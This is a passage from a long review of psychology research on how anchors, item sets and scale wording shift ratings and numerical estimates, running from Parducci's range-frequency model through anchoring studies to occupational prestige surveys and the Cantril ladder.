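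Dai Prà's ratings for every pair of anchors were also somewhat higher than the straight-line rule predicts. To test whether frequency could be the cause, Masin and Busetto ran their own experiment with 44 students. The anchors were always 5.3 and 64.4 centimetres, so the range was constant. One group saw the anchors once before the first session, then before every line in the second. The other group saw them before every line in the first session and not at all in the second. Showing the anchors before every line changes the frequencies a great deal, because two-thirds of the lines a person sees are then extreme ones.

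The first group's ratings rose with length at a different rate in the two sessions, and the second group's ratings hardly changed. Masin and Busetto count both results against Parducci's model. The first result is weak evidence, because they treat the frequency term, *F*, as the same constant for all lines. If *F* is instead an item's rank, with the anchors counted, the nine rated lines run from about a third to two-thirds of the way up the ranking when the anchors appear every time, and from near the bottom to near the top when they don't. The model would then predict a change in slope.

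The second group is more of a problem for the model, because its ratings should have changed too. At least two things could explain this without ruling out the model. The anchors were red and the lines to rate were black, so students may not have ranked them together. Students who had spent a session learning which number goes with which length may also have kept using those pairings. The German psychologist Haubensak built a model on that idea, in which people remember earlier items along with the ratings they gave them and place each new item between its nearest neighbours. But Haubensak's model leaves out the end anchors, so Masin and Busetto reject it too.

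Parducci and Douglas Wedell found in 1986 that the frequency effect shrinks as the number of response categories grows. In the model, this means *w* moves toward 1. A plausible reason is that a person rating many weak items with only three categories has to put some of them in the middle category to tell them apart, while a person with a hundred categories can rate them 11, 14 and 18. More categories should therefore reduce the effect of an uneven mix of items, but they don't reduce the effect of a remote anchor, because the straight-line rule stretches a 100-point scale by the same proportion as a 7-point one.

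The crowding of ratings could also reflect a real loss of discrimination, though Masin and Busetto attribute it mostly or entirely to the use of numbers. *Anchor effects on the discrimination of pitch* gives some evidence for such a loss. When people rated tones of 1,000 to 2,000 hertz, or 2,000 to 3,000 hertz, a 750-hertz anchor appeared to make them worse at telling the tones apart. Wide rating categories might still explain that result. But in a second experiment people compared pairs of tones, with a standard of 1,500 hertz and no rating scale, and they were still worse at telling the two apart when a 750-hertz tone filled the pause between them. The low tone may have interfered with their memory of the first tone. That effect would go beyond how people label tones, but it would be specific to anchors they actually hear.

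### Why a near anchor pulls ratings toward it

Bless and Schwarz (2010) group Helson, Parducci and Volkmann as theorists who hold that the surrounding items change the standard a person compares things with. They credit such theories with specifying particularly well when contrast will occur, but the theories account less well for assimilation.

In the 1958 experiment, four of the five other weights were lighter than the 125-gram weight, so without an anchor its *F* is 0.8. The 141-gram anchor doesn't change the range. But if the anchor counts as an item every time a student lifts it, only four of every eleven other items are lighter than 125 grams. *F* then drops to 0.36, and with *w* at one half the predicted rating falls by about one category, from 5 to 4, whereas the students' actual ratings rose.

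Parducci, Perrett and Marsh (1969), in *Assimilation and contrast as range-frequency effects of anchors*, nevertheless proposed to derive both assimilation and contrast from the same model. The range term can produce assimilation if raters use the anchor to mark the top of the scale and don't rank it among the items. Suppose a rater has been saving category 6 for a weight heavier than any she has lifted. A 141-gram anchor shows her that she doesn't need to, and her ratings go up. But the students in 1958 used category 6 about as often as the other categories before they had lifted any anchor, so they weren't saving it, and the top of their range can't have been far above 141 grams.

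In 1962, Parducci and Marshall offered a different explanation that preserved adaptation-level theory. According to Holland and Lockhead, they assumed that when an experiment ties responses closely to particular items, people stop judging each item against all the earlier ones and compare it with the one just before, so the anchor serves as a standard. This alone doesn't explain why ratings should be too high, but Holland and Lockhead add a reason: people's memory of the standard drifts toward the average of the items they have met.

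The six weights span 86 grams in five steps, or about 17 grams a step. A student who remembers the 141-gram anchor correctly finds the 125-gram weight 16 grams lighter and rates it about 5.1. If his memory of the anchor has drifted down to 135 grams, the difference is only 10 grams and he rates the weight about 5.4. With a light anchor, his memory drifts upward and his ratings come out too low, so they again shift toward the anchor.

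Drift in the memory of the anchor can also explain why assimilation gives way to contrast. If a student remembers the 347-gram anchor as 300 grams, the straight-line rule gives the 141-gram weight a rating of 2.8 instead of 2.5. Both are far below the 6 it would get without an anchor, so stretching the range changes the rating much more than the memory error does. When the anchor is close to the end of the set, the range hardly stretches, and the memory error accounts for almost all of the effect.

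Holland and Lockhead tested the idea on loudness. Three graduate students rated ten tones from 1 to 10, making 8,100 judgments in all, and saw the correct number after each one. Tones 5 and 6, which should have averaged 5.5, averaged 6.3 when they came after one of the two loudest tones and 4.7 when they came after one of the two quietest. Tones from two or more trials back had the opposite effect, so the next rating tended to be lower if several of them had been loud. Both results follow if people compare each tone with their memory of the last one and earlier tones distort that memory.

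Some simpler explanations fit less well. The students repeated their previous answer in 13.8 per cent of trials, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. But after a loud tone, their most common answers to several other tones were also higher, which repetition can't explain. The students also did not overcorrect, since they did about the same after answers two steps too high as after answers two steps too low.

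Still, those students had to remember a new tone as the standard on every trial, while Sherif and colleagues' students lifted the same anchor 300 times in a session and probably remembered it better. The tone experiment does not measure how far a standard drifts under those conditions.

Ward and Lockhead looked to the task to explain why some earlier studies found assimilation and others found contrast. In the studies that found assimilation, experimenters had told people which label belonged to which item. In most of those that found contrast, people had worked out their own labels. Long's work with sounds fits this pattern especially well. Judgments moved toward the preceding sound in pilot work, where Long told listeners the exact range of sounds to expect, and away from the preceding sound in the main experiment, where Long withheld the range. Ward and Lockhead's own listeners, who knew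 the label of every tone, showed assimilation to the preceding tone with or without feedback.

But labels can't be the whole explanation, because Sherif and colleagues told their students to call the anchor 6 in all nine sessions, and ratings still rose or fell depending on its weight. Ward and Lockhead also set aside experiments with only two items, where people showed contrast even though the experimenter had specified the responses. Labels may determine whether people use the last item as a standard, with distance determining how much that standard stretches the scale.

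### Marsh and Parducci: good and bad company

*Natural anchoring at the neutral point of category rating scales* (Marsh and Parducci, 1978) tested whether people's moral judgments of a behaviour depend on the other behaviours they are rating. In the first study, as Brewer and Chapman describe it, people rated behaviours such as working at a summer camp for blind children on a scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very good", with "neutral" in the middle. Everyone rated the same 27 target behaviours, which ranged from low to high in morality according to a pilot study. Mixed in with these were 29 others, which were low, medium or high in morality depending on the group.

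The targets got higher ratings alongside bad behaviours than alongside good ones, which is the contrast that McGarvey had found. One improvement on her method is that nobody could tell which items were the anchors, because they were unlabelled and scattered among the targets. The experimenter also didn't ask anyone to tie a behaviour to an end of the scale, so the raters can't have been obeying an instruction about the ends. Another explanation of contrast is that raters correct for the anchors' influence, but Brewer and Chapman point out that people could hardly have corrected for anchors they had not noticed.

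Marsh and Parducci's experiment differs from McGarvey's in an important way, because McGarvey told people what an end of the scale stood for, whereas Marsh and Parducci added items. In the range-frequency model, an instruction about an end moves *R*. Adding 29 items can also move *R*, and will move *F* unless the items fall evenly among the targets. The effect of frequency could be large. The middle one of 27 targets has 13 below it. Adding 29 worse behaviours puts 42 of the 55 other items below it, while adding 29 better ones leaves only 13 below. With *w* at one half, its rating on a seven-point scale would be 4.8 with the worse behaviours and 3.2 with the better ones, even if the range stayed the same. Marsh and Parducci's targets already ran from low to high, so frequency may account for much of the effect.

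McGarvey is therefore the source to consult on the effect of changing a questionnaire's wording from "very good" to "best imaginable". Marsh and Parducci cover the effect of using the same questionnaire to rate a worse batch of items.

The title of their paper points to the middle of the scale. "Neutral" could be a natural anchor for judging moral behaviour, as the horizontal is for judging slanted lines. People may have a fairly definite idea of an act that is neither good nor bad, but a less definite idea of how bad "very, very bad" is. If so, a behaviour that people regard as neutral should keep its rating whatever other behaviours are rated with it, and contrast should grow with distance from the middle. Both theories, in the simple form given here, lack a fixed point of this kind. In Helson's, the average of past and present items sets the neutral point, and in Parducci's, an item falls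 in the middle category because of its place in the range and its rank.

A fixed middle would also change how to read a rating. On a scale from 1 to 7 with only the ends described, a 4 for a carpenter's prestige means little without a list of the other occupations. If the middle category means "neither good nor bad" and raters use it that way, a rating above it at least shows that the rater approves of the behaviour, whichever other behaviours are rated with it. The difference between a 5 and a 6 would still depend on the other behaviours in the set.

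### How long the company counts

The range-frequency model assumes the set of items is known, but a rater has to remember it. Brewer and Chapman studied this in 2003 using health hazards. Nearly 300 college students first rated either two or eight hazards that were extreme in likelihood or controllability, such as getting frostbite or sneezing twice in a day. They then rated eight moderate hazards, such as spraining an ankle, from 0 to 100 percent. Contrast appeared only in the first moderate hazard they rated, and only if they rated it on the same quality as the extreme ones.

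If students had compared each hazard with all those they had already seen, the second and third moderate hazards should have shown contrast too, because the extreme hazards would still have been among the lowest or highest in that set. Brewer and Chapman conclude that the effect depends on whether the anchor is still in mind and relevant to the question. This may not apply to Marsh and Parducci's behaviours, because a percentage has ends that everybody understands. A student who gives a sprained ankle a 50 per cent chance has less freedom to reinterpret the scale than one who has to choose between "bad" and "very bad". Marsh and Parducci also presented extreme items throughout the list, so their raters had no chance to forget them.

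### When the order changes as well

Within any one set, the range-frequency model never puts a worse item above a better one. An item with a higher latent value has a higher *R* and an *F* that is at least as high, so changing the range or the mix of items can change the gaps between ratings but not their order. These effects are therefore less of a concern for anyone who only wants to know which of two items in a set people like more.

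In *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, Wedell and Pettibone (1999) showed people schematic faces that varied in the gap between the eyes and the width of the nose, and shifted the range of widths from one set to another. When people rated how wide the features were, their ratings showed the contrast that Parducci's model predicts. When they rated how pleasant the faces were, even the order of preference reversed.

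Unlike judged width, pleasantness peaks at an ideal nose width and falls as the nose gets wider or narrower. Wedell and Pettibone could model the reversals by letting this ideal move toward the average of the faces in the set. For example, if the ideal width is 4, people prefer a nose of 5 to a nose of 7. After a run of wide noses, the ideal may have moved to 7, and people then prefer the nose of 7. The average that Helson put at the centre of every judgment therefore still helps predict what people like.

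A stretched scale can't produce such a reversal, so either the faces must have become more or less pleasant to the people who saw them, or those people must have changed their minds about what "pleasant" meant. The same could happen with any quality that has an ideal amount, such as the sweetness of a drink or the length of an answer. After reading twenty long answers, a person may prefer a longer answer than she would have chosen before, and rescaling her ratings would not recover her earlier preference.

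## 1974 to 2026: numbers as anchors, and whether they change the judgment or only the answer

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported one of the best-known experiments on numerical anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent among those whose wheel stopped at 65, even though the number had no bearing on the true percentage.

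Psychologists have since found numerical anchoring in judgments of house prices, prison sentences, river lengths and much else. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, puts the average at about 0.8 standard deviations. This is large for psychology, and it remains large after correcting for unpublished studies that found no effect. The effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number, when people just happen to see it, or when it concerns a different dimension from the estimate, such as weight instead of height.

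### Why estimates move toward a number

Ratings usually move away from a remote anchor, as they did with weights and occupations, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's estimates moved toward the anchor. In a rating experiment, the anchor changes what the numbers mean. If the top of a six-point scale is attached to a weight of 347 grams instead of 141, a 6 means something heavier, so the other weights get lower numbers. In an estimation experiment, the units already have a fixed meaning. A high anchor doesn't change the length of a metre, but it gives people a number that they can treat as a possible answer or a starting point.

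Imhoff and Barker produced both contrast and anchoring with the same pictures. In their first experiment, 158 people estimated the number of dots in a pattern of about 500, shown beside a second pattern that had up to 400 dots more or fewer. The more dots the second pattern had, the lower the estimates were. In the second experiment, a caption gave the exact number of dots in the second pattern, and the estimates of 790 people moved toward that number instead. This effect was about five times as strong as the earlier contrast, though it stopped growing once the patterns differed by about 300 dots. A third experiment, which randomly assigned people to see the caption or not, confirmed the reversal.

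The caption also gave people useful information. Someone who sees that the second pattern has nearly twice as many dots, and reads that it has 900, can work out that the first has about 500. If she underestimates the difference between the patterns, her estimate will be too close to 900. This may explain some of the pull, and Sherif and colleagues' students may have made a similar mistake when they rated a weight too close to a nearby anchor. But remote anchors pushed ratings away in the weight study, whereas remote dot patterns still drew estimates in. That makes sense if the direction depends on how the anchor affects the scale, because calling 347 grams a "6" changes what 6 means, but calling 900 dots "900" doesn't change what 500 means.

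### Stopping too soon

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves toward a more sensible answer, and stops too early. In a later version of the theory, the person stops at the first number that seems plausible. Imhoff and Barker's police officer might think a protest has between 2,000 and 5,000 people. If the officer starts from 20, he or she stops at 2,000, and if the officer starts from 150,000, he or she stops at 5,000.

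This explains why the captions' effect levelled off. Once an anchor lies outside the plausible range, moving it further out shouldn't change where the person stops. There is also some evidence that people move in steps. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Frech and colleagues in which people recorded every step they took, and the steps all went in one direction and got smaller. However, the task was a price negotiation, where people are used to moving in steps.

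Plausible anchors are harder to explain. Northcraft and Neale found in 1987 that the price people put on a house actually listed at $74,900 depended on whether they had seen an anchor of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900. All four anchors were believable, so it isn't clear why anyone would adjust away from them, or how far.

Röseler and colleagues turned the theory into a simple formula so that they could test it. A person checks the number she has in mind, moves it by a fixed amount if it seems wrong, pauses, and checks again. After time *t*,

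adjustment = (size of a step) × (number of whole pauses that fit into *t*)

until she has taken all the steps she is going to take. If she starts at 1,000 kilometres and comes down 100 kilometres every two seconds, she will have reached 800 after four seconds and 500 after ten. People in a hurry should therefore stay closer to the anchor.

In four studies with 898 people, Röseler and colleagues found no sign that time pressure affected anchoring. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave either half or twice the true length, and some had only two minutes for 30 rivers. A high hint raised estimates by an average of 1,629 kilometres in the hurried group and 1,507 in the unhurried group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study with well-known anchoring questions also found a clear anchoring effect but no effect of time.

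These results are evidence against adjustment that takes several seconds. If people finish adjusting within a second or two, or take their steps faster when hurried, a time limit might make no difference. Röseler and colleagues recognise both possibilities. They want to discard the present version of the theory but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a better one.

Another of their studies is more relevant to rating scales, although they did not design it for that purpose. Nobody can read a question and type a four-digit number in four seconds, so they had 290 people estimate the distance between two cities by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 kilometres. A mark on the line, 40 per cent above or below the true distance, showed the anchor. This time the estimates moved away from the anchor. For cities 411 kilometres apart, people clicked at 600 to 650 kilometres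 on average when the mark was at about 250, and at 415 to 455 when it was at about 575.

This looks like the contrast found with ratings, and the line resembles a rating scale, with two labelled ends and a position to choose between them. But the hints may explain the result. In the river study, people learned from hints whether the true length was above or below the anchor. If the hints about cities worked the same way, a person with no idea of the distance might click halfway along the part of the line that the hint hadn't ruled out, at about 775 kilometres with the low mark and 290 with the high one. Such guesses would produce contrast without any change in how far apart the cities seemed.

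### Evidence that comes to mind

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed that anchoring comes mostly from the comparison question. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might imagine a river running the length of the United States. If the question mentions 200 miles, she might think only of the stretch in Louisiana. In each case she looks for reasons why the anchor could be right, and those reasons are still fresh in her mind when she gives her own estimate. Strack and Mussweiler call this selective accessibility. On this account, the anchor changes the latent value, because the river seems longer to someone who has just been thinking about how far it stretches.

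If this is right, an anchor's effect should depend on what people compare with it. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a landmark, either the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral, was larger or smaller than an anchor on one dimension, such as height. The students then estimated either that dimension or another one, such as width. Estimates after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. If the students had simply remembered the anchor as a number, it should have affected both estimates equally.

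In a second study, Strack and Mussweiler asked another 32 students whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below an anchor of either −20 °C or −50 °C. Students who then estimated the Antarctic temperature gave answers closer to the anchor, while those who estimated the temperature in Hawaii gave answers further from it. Half of the questions were about the birth years of Aristotle and Kant, where the pattern was weaker. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people use their thoughts of a cold place as evidence when they judge the same place, and as a standard of comparison when they judge a very different one.

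Both studies had only eight people in each group, so their results are fragile. Frederick and Mochon later ran a larger version of the first and found that an anchor for one dimension of an object affected estimates of another dimension, as long as the anchor and the estimate were in the same units.

In their third study, Strack and Mussweiler timed 67 students. The students took longer over the comparison and less time over the estimate after a plausible anchor than after an absurd one, such as 45,000 kilometres for the German river Elbe. One would expect this if comparing with a plausible anchor had already made them gather the evidence they needed for the estimate. The slower estimates after absurd anchors also fit adjustment, though, since a person who starts further from the answer has further to adjust.

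Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified. They cite failures to replicate one of its key results and a study by Štěpán Bahník, which found that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor. The basic anchoring effect is much better established than this explanation of it.

### Pounds, feet and a seven-point scale

According to both the adjustment and selective accessibility theories, an anchor affects what a person believes about the thing she is estimating. Under scale distortion, that belief stays the same and the anchor changes only how big a number seems, so 1,000 pounds seems like a lot after a much smaller number.

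The test for whether an anchor changes the judgment or only the answer goes back to Krantz and Campbell (1961) and the psychologist Harry Upshaw. If an anchor has changed people's impression of something, other measures of that impression should change too, but if it has changed only how they use one scale, their answers on another scale should stay the same. For example, someone who has come to think of giraffes as small animals should give lower estimates of their weight and height, and perhaps of how much they eat.

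Frederick and Mochon applied this reasoning in *A scale distortion theory of anchoring* (2012). People who estimated only a giraffe's weight gave a mean of 1,254 pounds, while those who had first estimated a raccoon's weight in pounds gave a mean of 709. But when people had first rated the raccoon's heaviness on a seven-point scale, the mean was 1,265 pounds, almost the same as without the raccoon. These people had also just thought about how heavy a raccoon is, so their estimates should have fallen too if the raccoon made giraffes seem lighter. Estimates of the giraffe's height did not change either.

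The unchanged ratings are stronger evidence than the unchanged heights. If a giraffe keeps its proportions, its weight rises with the cube of its height, so a 43 per cent fall in weight, from 1,254 to 709 pounds, corresponds to a fall in height of only about 17 per cent, such as from 18 feet to 15. People may also have a firmer idea of how tall giraffes are than of how much they weigh. A real change in the imagined giraffe could therefore be hard to detect in the height estimates even if it was obvious in the weight estimates.

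In 2013 Mochon and Frederick tested whether an anchor needs to be a number. They asked people whether a camera costs more or less than $6, $900, a pack of batteries or a washing machine. The batteries and the washing machine actually cost about $6 and $900. People then estimated the camera's price at $164 after the low number and $376 after the high one, but at $158 after the batteries and $189 after the washing machine, a difference that could easily be chance. The number $900 seems to have raised the estimates, rather than the thought of something expensive.

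A number doesn't affect every later answer in the same unit, though. Mochon and Frederick found that estimating the weight of a raccoon changed people's estimates for a giraffe, but estimating the weight of a tricycle did not. So people can't be using a single scale of pounds that stretches or shrinks for everything. They seem to have a separate sense of how many pounds is a lot for an animal.

### An elephant in tons

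Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, suspected that Frederick and Mochon had found no effect across scales because they had left out the comparison question that most anchoring experiments include. They had 835 people estimate the weight of a giraffe in pounds. One group estimated only the giraffe and gave a mean of 1,131 pounds. The other groups first estimated the weight of an elephant, in pounds or in tons, and some of them also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. The table shows these groups' mean estimates for the giraffe.

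| Unit for the elephant | No comparison question | With comparison question |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | 1,488 | 1,593 |
| Tons | 1,065 | 1,588 |

Without the comparison question, the results match Frederick and Mochon's: the elephant raised estimates for the giraffe only when people had judged it in pounds. With the question, the unit made no difference. The median elephant weighed three tons, so a number that had simply stuck in people's minds should have lowered their estimates. (The effect with tons depends on leaving out five people who put the giraffe at less than 10 pounds, but they had almost certainly answered in tons.)

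Scale distortion can still explain this if the comparison led people to convert three tons into 6,000 pounds. Harris and Speekenbrink therefore tried two quantities with no simple conversion between them. People who first estimated a wolf's weight and said whether a giraffe weighs more put the giraffe's height at 16.5 feet, 17 per cent below the 19.8 feet given by people who were asked only about height. That difference happens to be the size one would expect from the fall in weight estimates that Frederick and Mochon found.

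The next experiment suggests that a heavy anchor does not raise estimates of a giraffe's height. Harris and Speekenbrink asked people whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a random number of pounds, which was just over 100 for some and just over 4,000 for others. Although the high number was about forty times the low one, the mean height estimate was 15.3 feet after the low number and 15.7 after the high one, compared with 17.1 for people who had seen no number.

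Perhaps any question about a giraffe's weight makes people give a lower height. The experiment with the wolf can't rule this out, because it had no heavy anchor and the comparison group had answered no question about weight. Harris and Speekenbrink suggest instead that 4,000 pounds may have been too extreme to pull estimates upward. Either way, they have good evidence for anchoring between pounds and tons but much weaker evidence for anchoring between weight and height. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise finds weak or absent effects when the anchor and the estimate are on different dimensions.

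In their last experiment, which was closer to everyday life, people imagined a credit-card bill of $1,937.28 and said how much of it they would pay. Among those who didn't pay in full, the mean payment was $340 with no minimum on the bill, $221 with a minimum of $38.74, and $232 with a minimum of "2%". So a low minimum reduced payments even when it was stated as a percentage. But people can easily convert 2% of a bill into dollars, and a minimum might also suggest what others usually pay, so this experiment does little to distinguish between the theories.

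### Thirteen anchors in a row

Scale distortion should also be short-lived. If one number of metres changes how large others sound, the next number should change that again. Bahník designed the study in *Anchoring without scale distortion* around this prediction. In Prague, 512 people spun a kind of slot machine to get a random number from 1 to 1,000, and said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for 13 objects, with a new number each time. They then estimated the size of each object in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate.

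The anchors still worked, and going from the lowest to the highest raised the estimate of an object by about 234 metres. The anchor for the previous object made a difference of only about 18 metres, which could have been chance. If the most recent numbers set the scale, the previous object's anchor should have had the larger effect.

Supporters of scale distortion can reply that people might have settled on an estimate while answering the comparison question, when the scale was still distorted, and remembered it later. People might also have remembered the anchor itself, or each kind of object might have its own scale, as the raccoon and the tricycle suggest. But several of Bahník's questions were about similar things, such as the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, and the anchors affected those estimates too. If even two towers have separate scales, scale distortion explains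 far less than Frederick and Mochon intended.

Their own basic finding is sound, however. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, again found that an estimate of one thing draws the next estimate on the same scale toward it. Participants in such experiments aren't asked to compare the two things, and facts about raccoons are hardly evidence about giraffes, so selective accessibility explains little of this result, while scale distortion explains it well. When people compare an object directly with a number, they probably remember something about that object, whether it is the number, a first guess or a reason, and the memory can last through a dozen other questions. It would be surprising if one mechanism accounted for both effects.

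### The same test for contrast

These experiments concern estimates that move toward a number. Brewer and Chapman took Strack and Mussweiler's idea of changing the dimension and applied it to contrast, in which ratings move away from earlier items. In their study of health hazards, contrast appeared only in the first moderate hazard after the extreme ones, and only when students rated both on the same quality. After eight extreme hazards, students rated the first moderate hazard 0.69 standard deviations lower if the extreme ones had been high than if they had been low, but after only two there was no reliable effect.

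The failure to carry over to another quality does not show that the hazards changed only the use of a scale, because Brewer and Chapman had deliberately chosen two qualities that had little to do with each other. These were how likely a hazard is and how far a person can control it, and the correlation between them was only 0.23. A student who had come to think of a sprained ankle as unlikely would have no reason to think it less controllable, so her second rating should stay the same whether her impression had changed or only her use of the scale. Krantz and Campbell's test needs a second measure that should change if the impression has changed.

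The result is harder to explain as a general distortion of numbers. Both ratings were percentages, so if a run of high ones had changed how large "50 per cent" sounded, both qualities should have been affected. The next rating should also have gone up, as the figure for the giraffe did after the elephant, but it went down. Students seem to have compared the first moderate hazard with the extreme ones on the quality they had just been rating, and to have stopped once they had a moderate hazard to compare with instead.

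Brewer and Chapman admit that their study may have been too small to detect a weak effect across qualities. They conclude that one or two extreme questions in a survey are unlikely to cause contrast by accident. That conclusion applies to extreme items that people rate and then move on from, whereas an instruction about the end of the scale can stay in view for every item.

### What happens when an instruction redefines the top of the scale

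None of these theories was made for a rater who reads that 7 means "the best answer imaginable". The instruction changes the meaning of a number she was already using, rather than giving her a new one.

Under insufficient adjustment, she would start from the perfect answer at 7, work down and stop too soon, so her ratings would be too close to 7, which is assimilation. That might weaken the effect of the instruction, but it can't explain why ratings fall when the top of the scale moves further away. Selective accessibility could raise or lower her ratings. If she asks herself whether the answer in front of her could be perfect, she may notice its strengths and rate it higher. If she treats the perfect answer as very different, as Hawaii is from the Antarctic, the answer in front of her may seem worse by comparison.

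A change in how raters use the scale, as in the straight-line rule, predicts the observed pattern most directly. Frederick and Mochon suppose that a recent number briefly changes how large other numbers sound. An end-anchoring instruction instead defines what a number stands for, and the rater can apply that definition for as long as she remembers it. Bahník's results are therefore evidence against Frederick and Mochon's explanation of numerical anchoring, but not against the straight-line rule.

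The rater's opinion of the answers may also have changed. Frederick and Mochon's raccoon result is somewhat reassuring, since people could rate a very light animal without coming to think of giraffes as lighter. But the quality of an answer, unlike a giraffe's weight, depends partly on what the rater expects. In Wedell and Pettibone's study, people's order of preference among faces changed when they had seen a different range of noses, so standards for what is pleasant can also shift.

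A direct test would give two groups the same answers but different definitions of a 7, and ask how many minutes of editing each answer needs before they would send it to a customer. If the group whose 7 means a perfect answer gives lower ratings but estimates no more editing time than the other group, the instruction has changed only the ratings. Hunt and Volkmann's 1937 experiment with colours left this question open, and the later experiments with giraffes, cameras and towers answer it only by analogy. The best explanation of how end-anchoring instructions affect ratings is that they change how people use the scale, but the evidence that they leave opinions unchanged is still indirect.

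## 1990 to 2026: making ratings comparable between people and occasions

Designers of rating forms can deliberately change how raters interpret the top of a scale by telling them what it stands for. They can also change it by accident, through details they thought harmless, such as the examples that show people how to answer.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens had hoped to avoid fixed scale ends by asking people for ratios. Someone who thinks one job has four times the prestige of another can say so, and no top category limits her answer. Hardin and Birnbaum (1990), in *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige*, asked 50 students for such ratios. The printed examples ran from "one fourth" to "four times" for 26 of the students and from "one sixty-fourth" to "sixty-four times" for the other 24. Hardin and Birnbaum encouraged both groups to use other numbers if they wished. The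 median ratio of a physician's prestige to a trash collector's was 4 in the first group and 64 in the second.

The students seem to have treated the examples as the categories of a rating scale. Each example was double the one before, so a student who thought two jobs were half as far apart as physician and trash collector would say "2 times" in the first group and "8 times" in the second. Taking logarithms removes this difference, because log 2 is half of log 4 and log 8 is half of log 64. When Hardin and Birnbaum took logarithms of both sets of answers and rescaled them to put the trash collector at 0 and the physician at 10, a nurse came out at 6.1 in one group and 6.6 in the other, and a college professor at 8.1 and 8.3. The two groups had much the same opinion of the jobs, although their raw ratios were very different.

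Hardin and Birnbaum argue against leaving out the examples. They cite work by Barbara Mellers in which people chose their own numbers, and the answers varied enormously and still depended on the other items in the set. Without examples, the researcher knows less about what each person used as a reference point.

The numbers printed beside a scale can have a similar effect. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of 1,032 German adults, who rated their success in life on an 11-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw the steps numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to +5. The mean was 6.4 on the first version and 7.3 on the second, with both coded from 0 to 10. On the first, 34 per cent chose the middle step or lower, compared with 13 per cent on the second.

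Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what the bottom label meant. Next to a 0, "not at all successful" suggests a lack of success, but next to a −5 it suggests outright failure. The straight-line rule would predict the rise from 6.4 to 7.3 if the top stayed where it was and the bottom moved down by a third of the original range.

The effect also appeared when students rated their parents' success, and when 22 other students only read someone else's answers, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative number is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 22 students guessed that a man who rated his satisfaction with his health at −4 had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. They guessed 1.0 times when he had chosen 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, although both ratings are one step above the bottom of their scales.

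### Raters who agree on the order but not on the numbers

People use the numbers differently even when they fill in the same form. Henss (2025), in *A Somewhat Different Perspective on Occupational Prestige Ratings*, analyses a German online survey from 1999 in which 136 people rated the public esteem of 98 occupations. The instructions assigned 0 to the occupation with the lowest esteem and 100 to the one with the highest. Even so, one person's ratings averaged 33.5 and another's 65.3. The standard deviation of each person's ratings, a measure of their spread, ranged from 14.4 to 34.5.

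Henss compared the people with the lowest, middle and highest average ratings, 34 in each group. The three groups' mean ratings of the occupations correlated at 0.967 or more, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Groups with narrow, medium and wide spreads of ratings agreed just as closely. So the average ratings of a few dozen people will put occupations in almost the same order whether those people rate generously or harshly.

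Pairs of individual raters agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.594. A correlation stays the same if one person's ratings are all ten points higher than another's, or twice as spread out, so differences in level and spread can't have kept it below 1. People must also have disagreed about particular occupations, or answered some questions carelessly. For instance, men gave politicians an average rating of 45.6 and women gave them 63.7, although the sexes differed by less than 8 points on most occupations.

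A common correction is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and divide by their standard deviation. This works well when everyone has rated the same list. But if one person gets mostly weak items, their average is low because the items are weak, and subtracting it removes the difference in quality between those items and the ones other people rated.

The correction is also risky for comparisons over time, for the same reason. Henss reports that the lowest prestige score in American surveys rose from 13.7 to 19.1 between 1964 and 1989, and that the lowest score in Sweden rose from 8 to 14 between 2002 and 2018. The order of the occupations hardly changed. Henss interprets this as a gain in esteem for the jobs at the bottom. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if people had become reluctant to use low numbers. In Poland, 55 per cent of respondents used the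 full range of a five-point scale in 1967, but only 18.8 per cent did in 2008. Standardising each year's ratings would hide this change without showing what caused it.

Researchers can compare people's ratings of their height or age with the actual values. In *What's the measure?*, Hilbert, Pargent and colleagues asked 2,091 people for their age, height, weight, shoe size and income, then had them rate themselves on five-point scales, using statements such as "I am old", "I consider myself old" and "Others consider me old". The middle categories often covered unequal numbers of years or centimetres, whereas they would have been about equal if the ratings were only coarse measurements. The boundaries between categories also moved with the wording, and were most evenly spaced when people rated how others saw them.

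Someone who rates her own health or life gives only one rating, so there is no personal average to subtract. Researchers have therefore tried to give people a common reference point, or at least to find out which one each person uses.

### Ends that the rater chooses

Hadley Cantril, who had surveyed the early anchoring experiments with Sherif, let people define the ends of the scale themselves. In the scale that he and F. P. Kilpatrick introduced in 1960, a person first describes the best life she can imagine for herself and then the worst. She then says where she stands on a ladder with the best life at the top, usually numbered 10, and the worst at the bottom, numbered 0. The polling company Gallup uses a shorter version around the world, which asks people to imagine the best and worst possible lives but not to describe them.

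The ladder is better suited to measuring how far people's lives fall short of their own hopes than to finding out who has the better life. Two women with equally good lives will choose different steps if one can imagine a much better life than the other. A researcher may be able to see why from the descriptions, but can't tell from them how far apart the two women's ideals are.

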